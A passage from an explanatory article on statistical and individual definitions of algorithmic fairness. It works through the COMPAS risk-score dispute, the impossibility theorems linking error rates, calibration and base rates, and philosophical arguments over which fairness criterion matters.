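|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | *R* ⊥ *G* | A person's group tells you nothing about their score | Demographic parity |
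| Separation | *R* ⊥ *G*, given *Y* | If you know whether someone is qualified, their group tells you nothing more about their score | Equalized odds; equal opportunity is a weaker form |
| Sufficiency | *Y* ⊥ *G*, given *R* | If you know someone's score, their group tells you nothing more about whether they are qualified | Calibration within groups; predictive parity is a weaker form |

Most of these ideas are older than machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace them to research on educational and employment tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and that year Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values without recommending them. Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds in 1976. The research then largely stopped, and Cole wrote in 2001 that it had produced no generally accepted way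 to decide whether a test was fair.

When groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy definitions from different families at once. All three families are also limited because they use only the group, the score and the true answer. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases in which these three variables had exactly the same statistical pattern. In one, the best score used a person's race or a close proxy for it, while in the other it used only a feature such as income, which directly affected whether the person would repay a loan. Many people would judge the two scores differently, but no test based only on these variables can distinguish them.

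### Comparing individuals

Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly, an idea now known as individual fairness. For any two people *x* and *y*, it requires

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* measures how different the two people are in ways that matter for the task, *M* gives each person's chances of each outcome, and *D* measures how different those chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* can be the difference between their chances of a yes.

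*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) shows one way to measure the distance between job applicants. For experience, it divides the difference between two applicants by the largest difference in the data. If the largest is 20 years, applicants with 12 and 14 years are 0.1 apart. If only experience mattered, their chances of an interview could differ by at most 10 percentage points. A fixed threshold can break this rule because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it have chances of 0% and 100%. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow decisions to be partly random.

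Agreeing on the distance is difficult. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. A distance that measures experience in years, for example, might disadvantage women who have taken time off to care for children. The distance could account for unequal opportunities by treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of another group. But the formula cannot settle whether it should, which is itself a dispute about fairness.

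Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead compare a person with an imagined version of the same person who belongs to another group. For a member of group A whose other details are *x*, the chance of each answer must satisfy

P(*Ŷ*(*G*←A) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ*(*G*←B) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A)

The arrow means that the person's group is set to A or B while the background facts that the group did not cause stay the same. Calculating the imagined answer takes three steps:

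1. Use the person's application to estimate background facts that nobody observed, such as their underlying ability.
2. Change their group.
3. Work out how the change would have affected the rest of the application, and what the system would then answer.

The last step distinguishes counterfactual fairness from the experiments that change only the name on a résumé. A woman who took a career break might not have taken one if she had been a man. A tool that ignores names but penalises career breaks would pass the name experiments but could still violate counterfactual fairness.

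The third step requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what. Data alone usually cannot confirm these assumptions, and two researchers with different models could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which imagined worlds to compare. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the definition amounts to little more than equal selection rates, a disputed claim.

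Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, distinguish definitions that limit disparities between groups from those that limit the influence of traits such as race or sex on decisions. This resembles the distinction between disparate impact and disparate treatment. Counterfactual fairness limits the influence of such traits, as does the simpler idea of hiding them from the system.

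### Why hiding race or sex is not enough

Researchers call this idea fairness through blindness or unawareness. It fails partly because other features act as proxies. *Classification* explains that many features together can reveal a person's group, even if each is only a weak clue. Suppose two equally large groups differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation on each of *n* independent features. The best possible guess about someone's group is then right with probability Φ(0.1√*n*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature gives 54% accuracy, 100 features give 84% and 400 give 98%.

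Even without such clues, ignoring group membership would not guarantee that a tool met any of the definitions. A tool that selected people only on their true qualifications would violate demographic parity in the hiring example, because the groups have different base rates. Ignoring group membership can also cause errors. Dwork and colleagues imagine that the most talented students in one group study engineering, while those in another study finance. An employer that favours finance graduates from both groups will choose the wrong people from the first group. That group will have a lower true positive rate and a lower positive predictive value, and equally talented people will get different decisions.

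Kusner and colleagues show that hiding race can even make a fair system unfair. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge members of that race. If its model also includes race, the insurer can separate the preference for red from the aggression, and in a simple linear model the resulting prices are counterfactually fair.

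Evidence from one company suggests that blindness may also change less than people expect. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) designed an algorithm that gave interviews to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, so that it could learn from the results. In simulations using the company's records, it selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the company's recruiters did, even without information about race, ethnicity and gender. Hiding that information mainly led it to select more Asian and fewer white applicants.

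### Which definitions can anyone check?

Demographic parity is the easiest to check in hiring, because an employer needs only its decisions and each applicant's group. The other group definitions depend on who was qualified, and an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the employer in the example hires everyone on the shortlist and later learns that 400 of the 450 people from group A and 160 of the 240 from group B were qualified. It can calculate both positive predictive values and see that predictive parity fails. But it does not know how many of the people it rejected, 550 from group A and 760 from group B, were qualified. If none were, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all were, it is 42% for group A (400 of 950) and 17% for group B (160 of 920). The true positive rates could therefore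 be equal, as equal opportunity requires, or either group's rate could be much higher than the other's. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops ranges of this kind for the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

Checking fairness only among the people who were accepted can be misleading. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a system designed to minimise the disparity among accepted people can learn to mask the disparity in the whole population.

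Li and colleagues faced this problem at a Fortune 500 company, which knew the results only for applicants it had interviewed. They tried three ways round it:

- They compared the algorithms' scores with the results of people the company had interviewed. This avoids guessing, but says nothing directly about the others.
- They estimated the results of people without interviews from those of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This works only if recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. The assumption is plausible here because recruiters had little more than the résumés to go on.
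- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants at random to stricter or more lenient recruiters. People chosen by strict recruiters did no better later, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting hidden talent.

By the second method, the company would hire 27% of the people the exploratory algorithm chose for interview, compared with 10% of those its recruiters chose. A conventional algorithm reached 32% but would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 9.4% to 4.2%, while the exploratory one raised it to 24.3%. All these comparisons measured whether an applicant received and accepted a job offer. If interviewers were prejudiced, the comparisons would treat their prejudiced decisions as correct, so estimating the missing results does not solve the problem of biased labels.

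Face matching is easier to test because laboratory testers know who is in each photograph. They can measure true and false positive rates for every group, as the British testers did, and so check equalized odds directly. They cannot establish predictive parity for real searches, because the positive predictive value depends on how often the people the police look for are in the gallery. On the street, police can check their alerts, but they seldom learn about wanted people whom the cameras missed.

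In content moderation, a company can keep copies of the posts its filter removes as well as those it leaves up. It can then ask people to label a random sample of both and estimate every rate in the hiring table. The obstacle is that people disagree about the labels, since annotators judge the same tweet differently when they know the writer's dialect. Outsiders usually see only the posts that remain.

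Researchers can partly test whether a system meets the individual definitions by submitting the same résumé under two names or the same message in two dialects. If the name is irrelevant to the job, the distance between the two applications is zero, and individual fairness requires that they have the same chance of success. Testing people who differ in other ways requires an agreed measure of distance, and testing counterfactual fairness requires a causal model.

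Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that neither the group definitions nor counterfactual fairness can be applied directly when demographic information is incomplete. The Workday plaintiffs, the police and social media companies have all lacked some of this information.

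## Why can no single system satisfy all the definitions?

The definitions use the same four outcomes but divide them by different totals, and the base rate determines how those totals are related. If two groups have different base rates, a system that makes mistakes usually cannot equalise one measure without making another unequal. This became widely known in 2016 through a dispute about a score used in American criminal courts.

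### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 with court and jail records of new arrests over the next two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would be arrested again.

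| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, arrested again (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, not arrested again (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, arrested again (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, not arrested again (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
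| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score.

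Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score was about equally accurate for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one were arrested again. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the program in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, where they found that a given score corresponded to about the same risk in both groups. ProPublica had correctly shown that COMPAS violated equalized odds, while Northpointe had correctly shown that it roughly satisfied predictive parity.

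When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of a new arrest, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives, so the gap did not depend on the lower threshold that some critics objected to. Differences in criminal records did not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

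Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had misapplied a cutoff date, which raised the overall share of people arrested again in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error probably makes the positive predictive values in the table too high, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction.

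The dispute led researchers to ask whether a better program could satisfy both sides. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups working separately concluded that it could not, because Black defendants were rearrested more often. Researchers studying educational tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

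### The equation that links the rates

Chouldechova showed the conflict with an equation that follows from the table of outcomes. Suppose a group has *N* members and a base rate of *p*.

1. The true answer is yes for *pN* people, and the system says yes to a share of them equal to the true positive rate (TPR). The number of true positives is therefore TPR × *pN*.
2. The true answer is no for (1 − *p*)*N* people, so the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*.
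3. Among all the people who get a yes, a share PPV are true positives and the rest, 1 − PPV, are false positives. The number of false positives divided by the number of true positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Putting the first two quantities into that ratio and rearranging gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the earlier example of 1,000 invented applicants, the equation gives 0.3/0.7 × 70/180 × 0.6 = 0.10, which matches the false positive rate of 10%.

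If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, *p*/(1 − *p*), is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so that group must also have a higher false positive rate, unless there are no false positives. No change to the software can alter this, because the equation follows from how these measures are defined.

The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS disparity came from the base rates. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and this ratio is the product of three others:

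1.91 = 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38

Even if predictive values and true positive rates had been equal, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Medium and high scores were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplied the disparity by 0.85. COMPAS also gave medium or high scores to 72% of the Black defendants who were arrested again but only 52% of the white ones, which multiplied it by 1.38.

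The equation makes some inequality between the groups inevitable, but not necessarily a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. ProPublica's headline, that bias in the scores is mathematically inevitable, therefore overstates the result. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the positive predictive value at 59% for both groups would require COMPAS to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, instead of 28%.

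Another option is to give up predictive parity. ProPublica reported that Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. The positive predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the same label now indicated a higher risk for a Black defendant. She acknowledged that equal outcomes have a drawback: "You would have to treat people differently."

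### Three ways to change the hiring tool

The same equation applies to the hiring tool from the previous section, which had equal error rates but a positive predictive value of 88.9% for group A and 66.7% for group B.

Suppose the employer wants a yes to be equally reliable for both groups and keeps the true positive rate at 80%. With a base rate of 20%, group B must then have a false positive rate of

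0.2/0.8 × 0.111/0.889 × 0.8 = 0.025

The tool could select only 20 of group B's 800 unqualified applicants, or 2.5%, compared with 10% in group A. Group B's selection rate would fall from 24% to 18%, which would strengthen its original complaint about unequal selection.

Suppose the employer instead raises group B's selection rate to 45%, the same as group A's. Group B has only 200 qualified members, so at least 250 of the 450 people selected will be unqualified. The positive predictive value can be at most 200/450, or 44.4%, and the false positive rate must be at least 250/800, or 31.25%.

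| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal PPV | Group B, equal selection rate (best case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 31.25% |
| Positive predictive value | 88.9% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% | 18% | 45% |

The employer could also satisfy two of the three conditions by equalising the positive predictive values (PPVs) and the false positive rates, and letting the true positive rates differ. With a PPV of 88.9%, group B's false positive rate cannot exceed 3.1%, even if the tool selects every qualified member of the group. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 3.1% at the same PPV, the tool would have to reject three-quarters of group A's qualified applicants.

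Tools that produce no false positives are an exception. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, a yes-or-no system can have equal error rates and equal positive predictive values only if it has no false positives or no true positives. A system without true positives is useless, but one without false positives could be very good. If the hiring tool selected 400 qualified people from group A, 160 from group B and nobody else, its true positive rate would be 80%, its false positive rate zero and its positive predictive value 100% in both groups.

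That tool's rejections would be less reliable for group A than for group B. Of the 600 people it rejected from group A, 100 (17%) would be qualified, compared with 40 (5%) of the 840 it rejected from group B. The tool would therefore fail sufficiency, which requires both acceptances and rejections to be equally reliable across groups.

### Why scores have the same problem

Using scores instead of yes-or-no answers does not avoid the conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions:

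- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People for whom the true answer is yes have the same average score in every group.
- People for whom the true answer is no have the same average score in every group.

The conditions on average scores are threshold-free versions of equal true positive and false positive rates. Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

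The proof starts with calibration. If 10 people have a score of 70%, calibration means that the true answer is yes for 7 of them, and their scores also add up to 7. The same is true at every other score, so a group's average score must equal its base rate, *p*. Now let *y* be the average score of people whose true answer is yes, and *x* the average score of the others. The group's average is a mixture of the two:

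*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*

which can be rewritten as

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

The conditions on average scores require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. For group A, with a base rate of 50%, the equation is *x* = 1 − *y*. For group B, with a base rate of 20%, it is *x* = 0.25(1 − *y*). Both equations hold only if 1 − *y* is zero, which makes *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Every qualified person then has a score of 100%, and everyone else has a score of zero. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and many other solutions exist.

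The previous section described calibrated scores for the hiring tool that gave equal error rates at a threshold of 50%. This is consistent with the theorem because the average scores were unequal. Qualified applicants averaged 74.7% in group A but only 54.4% in group B, while unqualified applicants averaged 25.3% and 11.4%. The error rates at the threshold did not reflect this difference, but an employer who invited the highest scorers first would reach the qualified members of group A before those of group B.

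Calibration alone usually leads to unequal error rates at a single threshold. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, studied the common case in which one group's share of the people who receive a score rises with the score. If a given score indicates the same risk in both groups, and higher scores indicate higher risk, that group must have a higher selection rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate at any threshold that does not give everyone the same result. This finding does not apply to the hiring tool because its two groups never receive the same score, which would be unusual in practice.

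COMPAS scores follow the pattern. Given the base rates in ProPublica's table, Camp's result implies that either the false negative rate had to be at least 1.31 times as high for white defendants, or the false positive rate had to be at least 1.25 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratios were 1.71 and 1.91, both well above the minimum.

#### How exact do the conditions have to be?

The conflict remains even if a system only has to satisfy the definitions approximately. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* shows that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or prediction is nearly perfect.

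Matsui Smola and Smola give a simple version of this limit. Measure a score's error for each person as its distance from the truth, so that a qualified applicant with a score of 80% has an error of 20 points. For calibrated scores, the gap in average scores between the groups, among either the qualified or the unqualified, must be at least

difference in base rates × average error

In the hiring example, the base rates differ by 30 points, so if the average error is 25 points, one of the gaps must be at least 7.5 points. If the base rates differed by only 2 points, with the same average error, the minimum would be half a point, which few people would notice. The conflict is serious when base rates are far apart and predictions are poor.

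### Conflicts with equal selection rates

Demographic parity conflicts with the other definitions too. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work out when a system can have equal selection rates as well as equal error rates. A group's selection rate combines the yeses given to people whose true answer is yes and to people whose true answer is no:

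selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

difference in selection rates = (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (TPR − FPR)

This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, qualified and unqualified people have the same chance of being selected, so the system is no better than a lottery. For the hiring tool, the difference is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which matches the gap between selection rates of 45% and 24%. A better tool with equal error rates across groups would have a larger gap, up to 30 points if it were perfect.

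Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank that selects mortgage applications for closer examination. A third of the 6,000 applicants who are experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 who are young workers. The table shows three possible selection systems.

| | Lottery | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, experienced / young | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
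| FPR, experienced / young | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 10% / 26% |
| Selection rate, experienced / young | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 30% / 30% |

The lottery satisfies both definitions but doesn't help the bank predict who will repay. An auditor who compared only selection rates would approve the system in the last column, even though it selects young people who would not repay at more than twice the rate of experienced people who would not. The auditor would also object to the system with equal error rates. This mathematical problem also arises in practice, because selection rates are often the only figures available.

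Equal selection rates and calibration are even harder to combine. A calibrated score averages to the group's base rate, so two groups with different base rates must have different average scores, and therefore different score distributions, even if the predictions are perfect.

Matsui Smola and Smola bring these results together in terms of the three families of definitions: independence (demographic parity), separation (equalized odds) and sufficiency (calibration). If base rates differ, the possible scores are:

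| Combination | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores unrelated to the true answer |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only scores that reveal the true answer with certainty |
| Independence and sufficiency | None |

### The Pokémon theorem

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when the data can take infinitely many values, passing a finite list of fairness criteria cannot guarantee that a system is fair, because it may still violate another criterion. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan, "Gotta catch 'em all". Unlike the earlier theorems, it applies even when base rates are equal.

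Most of these criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Suppose everyone in one group has 10 years' experience, while half of the other group has 5 years and half has 15. Comparing average experience shows no difference, but comparing how many people have more than 12 years shows a large one. Even if both checks were used, other pairs of groups could pass them and still differ in some other way.

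The proof represents the whole difference between two groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and the groups pass if that distance is zero. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so an arrow with nonzero length can be at right angles to all of them. The groups would then pass every criterion on the list but fail one that measured in the arrow's own direction.

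An infinite set of checks can sometimes establish that a system meets a fairness definition. For example, a system satisfies independence if its selection rates are equal across groups at every possible threshold. Equivalent checks exist for separation and sufficiency, but a system that passed the complete checks for any two families would face the conflicts in the table above.

The theorem is less damaging to audits than it may sound. It shows that some difference between the groups remains, but that difference could be irrelevant to the decision, such as a preference for a certain font on a résumé. It also does not apply when only a limited set of measurements matters. For a yes-or-no tool, each group's base rate, TPR and FPR determine every other rate in the table of outcomes, so if those three are equal across groups, all the other rates are too. The theorem does not cover individual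 or counterfactual fairness.

In practice, a short list of criteria can also detect most of the difference. Matsui Smola and Smola tested this on three datasets, using abstract criteria chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. By their measure, 2 criteria accounted for about 90% of the difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Reaching that level took 12 and 30 criteria in the other two datasets, both about income.

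They also argue that unfairness comes from the data, not the algorithm, because an algorithm would pass every test if two groups had identical data. This is true of an algorithm that ignores group membership, but it understates the algorithm's role. For example, Cognitec's and Idemia's face-matching programs had very different racial gaps on photographs of the same volunteers.

### What the theorems do not prove

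The comparison of Cognitec and Idemia also shows that many disparities are avoidable. The theorems rule out certain combinations of equal rates when base rates differ, but they are no excuse for a language model that gives different answers about the same résumé under two names, or a filter that rates "Some people are gay" as toxic. A company that cites the theorems in its defence should have to show that its disparity is no larger than they require.

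The size of an unavoidable disparity can vary with a tool's positive predictive value, the share of people it labels high risk who go on to reoffend. Suppose a tool had the base rates of the COMPAS data, and its true positive rate was 70% and its positive predictive value 60% for both groups. The false positive rates would be 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. With a positive predictive value of 90%, the false positive rates would be 8% and 5%. The ratio between the groups would be the same, but far fewer people would be wrongly labelled high risk.

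The theorems take base rates as given, but the recorded rates may not match the true ones. The COMPAS data record arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the recorded base rates will differ by more than the true rates of reoffending. The true rates could even be equal, in which case a score could satisfy every group definition when judged by actual offences but seem to violate some of them when judged by arrests.

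Police decisions also affect who is in the data. Camp imagines a county that arrests many more Black residents for minor offences. Suppose these arrests added 1,000 Black defendants to ProPublica's table, all with low scores and no later arrest. The base rate for Black defendants would fall from 51.4% to 40.5%, close to the rate for white defendants, and their false positive rate would fall from 44.8% to 28.8%. COMPAS would seem much fairer, although nothing had changed for the original defendants.

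Base rates can also change for better reasons. Bargh and colleagues recommend addressing the causes of the difference in base rates, which in their mortgage example might be young workers' lower incomes and less secure jobs. This would remove the conflict even if predictions were imperfect, but a bank or an employer can seldom do it alone. Replacing the software with a person would not remove the conflict, because the theorems apply to any way of making the decisions, including a judge's estimates of defendants' risks or a recruiter's ranking of applicants.

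## Which definition, if any, captures unfairness?

Probably no single definition captures unfairness. Some philosophers think calibration is the one statistical test a fair system must pass. Others think unequal error rates are a better sign of unfairness, and still others think comparing predictions with outcomes cannot settle the question. The dispute matters in practice because, when base rates differ between groups, anyone who uses an imperfect system has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

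### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) starts with a system that he expects everyone to accept as fair and checks which definitions it violates. If a fair system can violate a definition, then meeting that definition is not necessary for fairness.

In his thought experiment, each person is randomly given a coin and randomly sent to room A or room B. Each coin is biased and labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

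Room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. For simplicity, assume that each group's coins land heads in exactly these proportions.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (algorithm predicts heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
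| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31% | 48% |

The algorithm fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity even though the base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not explain these failures. Hedden lists 11 statistical definitions from the research literature, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups, which it satisfies because a given label means the same chance of heads in either room. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

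The example does not prove that calibration is necessary for fairness, because an algorithm that reads accurate labels would always be calibrated. Hedden argues that without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He doubts that calibration is enough for fairness. Calibration can also require an algorithm to use group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. The algorithm could give calibrated scores only by using the room. Hedden would rather allow that than give up calibration.

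### Are rooms like races?

Hedden accepts that his two rooms are not like real social groups. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there does not affect which coin a person has. Real groups with equal base rates would probably also have more similar spreads of risk than the rooms do. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary.

That is correct if the condition is meant to apply to every conceivable group. But someone could make the narrower claim that equal error rates are necessary when groups have a history of unequal treatment, and the rooms are not a counterexample to that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several views of this kind. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without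 making predictions unreasonably worse for others. Grant points out that poor people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan have a harder time showing that they would.

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object to the coins in Hedden's example rather than the rooms. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most predictions about people rely on data from other people who resemble them. They argue that this difference matters morally, so a definition that is unnecessary for coins may be necessary for job applicants. Hedden has a partial answer. He imagines assigning real people to rooms at random and predicting their behaviour with an algorithm that may use any features. The error rates could still differ between rooms without anyone being worse off because of their room. However, he assumes that each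 person's score is their true probability, and a developer who has only data about similar people cannot know that probability.

### Does a calibrated score mean the same thing for everyone?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) attacks the main argument for calibration on the grounds that everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 out of 10 to equal numbers of people in eight groups defined by race, age and sex. Among those people, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of each race and 80% of each age group, but for 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women.

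One of them is Emily, a white woman aged 20. Her chance of the outcome seems to be 80% if we classify her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we classify her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race does not solve it, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group. Hu concludes that calibration cannot guarantee that two people with the same score have the same risk.

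This is a good objection to calibration as a promise to individuals, but it is less damaging to calibration as a check on averages. If 70% of applicants with a score of 70% turned out to be suitable in one racial group and 90% in another, an employer would be systematically underrating the second group, whatever the right reference class for each person. Hu considers assurances about averages "cold comfort" to the people scored, but she does not rule out other reasons for valuing calibration.

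#### Eva's alternative

Benjamin Eva argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness either. In Hu's example, a score of 5% corresponds to a real accident risk of 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so the algorithm is harsher on old drivers. At a score of 10%, the comparison favours old drivers. Eva thinks the two errors offset each other, so the algorithm is fair between the age groups. Hu replies that this would not console an old driver with a good credit record, who is worse off because of an error that benefits somebody else.

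Eva proposes base rate tracking instead, which requires differences in groups' average scores to match the differences in their base rates. If 50% of one group and 20% of another are qualified, their average scores should be 30 points apart. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is strictly weaker than calibration, since every calibrated score meets it and some uncalibrated scores do too. The paper also shows that base rate tracking conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases, so adopting it still requires choosing between fairness criteria.

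The condition is too weak to establish fairness by itself. If an employer shuffled the scores at random within each group, the group averages would stay the same, but the scores would no longer provide any information about individuals. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva claims only that the condition is necessary for fairness. Even that is open to question. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people think it fair for airport security to screen every passenger in the same way despite differences in risk.

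### Hellman on belief and action

Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. Predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with a given score. Error rates bear on what the judge should do, and complaints of unfairness are usually about actions.

To separate belief from decision, she describes a doctor who recommends rabies treatment for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the decision differs because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than wrongly ordering someone to pay damages.

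Hellman also questions whether unequal accuracy is unfair in itself. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. To decide whether it is unfair to men, we would want to know whether its mistakes raise or lower their marks.

She therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The program appears to have treated wrongly labelling someone dangerous as a less serious mistake when the person was Black. If a court openly required less proof to convict Black defendants than white ones, that would clearly be disparate treatment.

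But Hellman accepts that the comparison can mislead, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, a fair court would produce very different error rates than if they arrested only people they had strong evidence against. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Her position is compatible with the coin example, where the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, but the difference has an innocent explanation. For race, she thinks there are good reasons to look for a less innocent one.

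Her distinction between belief and action is useful, but predictive accuracy still matters to fairness. If a score overstates one group's risk, a judge who believes it and applies the same threshold to everyone will detain members of that group on weaker grounds than others.

### Unequal errors under a single standard

Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a more general objection to comparing error rates. Even if a decision maker has accurate scores and applies the same threshold to everyone, the error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group.

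One of their examples is diabetes screening. In a version with invented numbers, a doctor offers a blood test to everyone whose risk of diabetes is above 10%. Each group has 1,000 people, and each person's risk is either 20% or 5%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk (tested) | 500 | 200 |
| People with a 5% risk (not tested) | 500 | 800 |
| Healthy people who are tested | 400 of 875 | 160 of 920 |
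| False positive rate | 45.7% | 17.4% |

Healthy people in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to have an unnecessary test, although the doctor treats people with the same risk identically. To bring group A's false positive rate down to group B's, the doctor would have to refuse the test to about 310 members of group A with a 20% risk, about 62 of whom would have diabetes. The doctor could instead test low-risk members of group B, which would mean more unnecessary tests for them.

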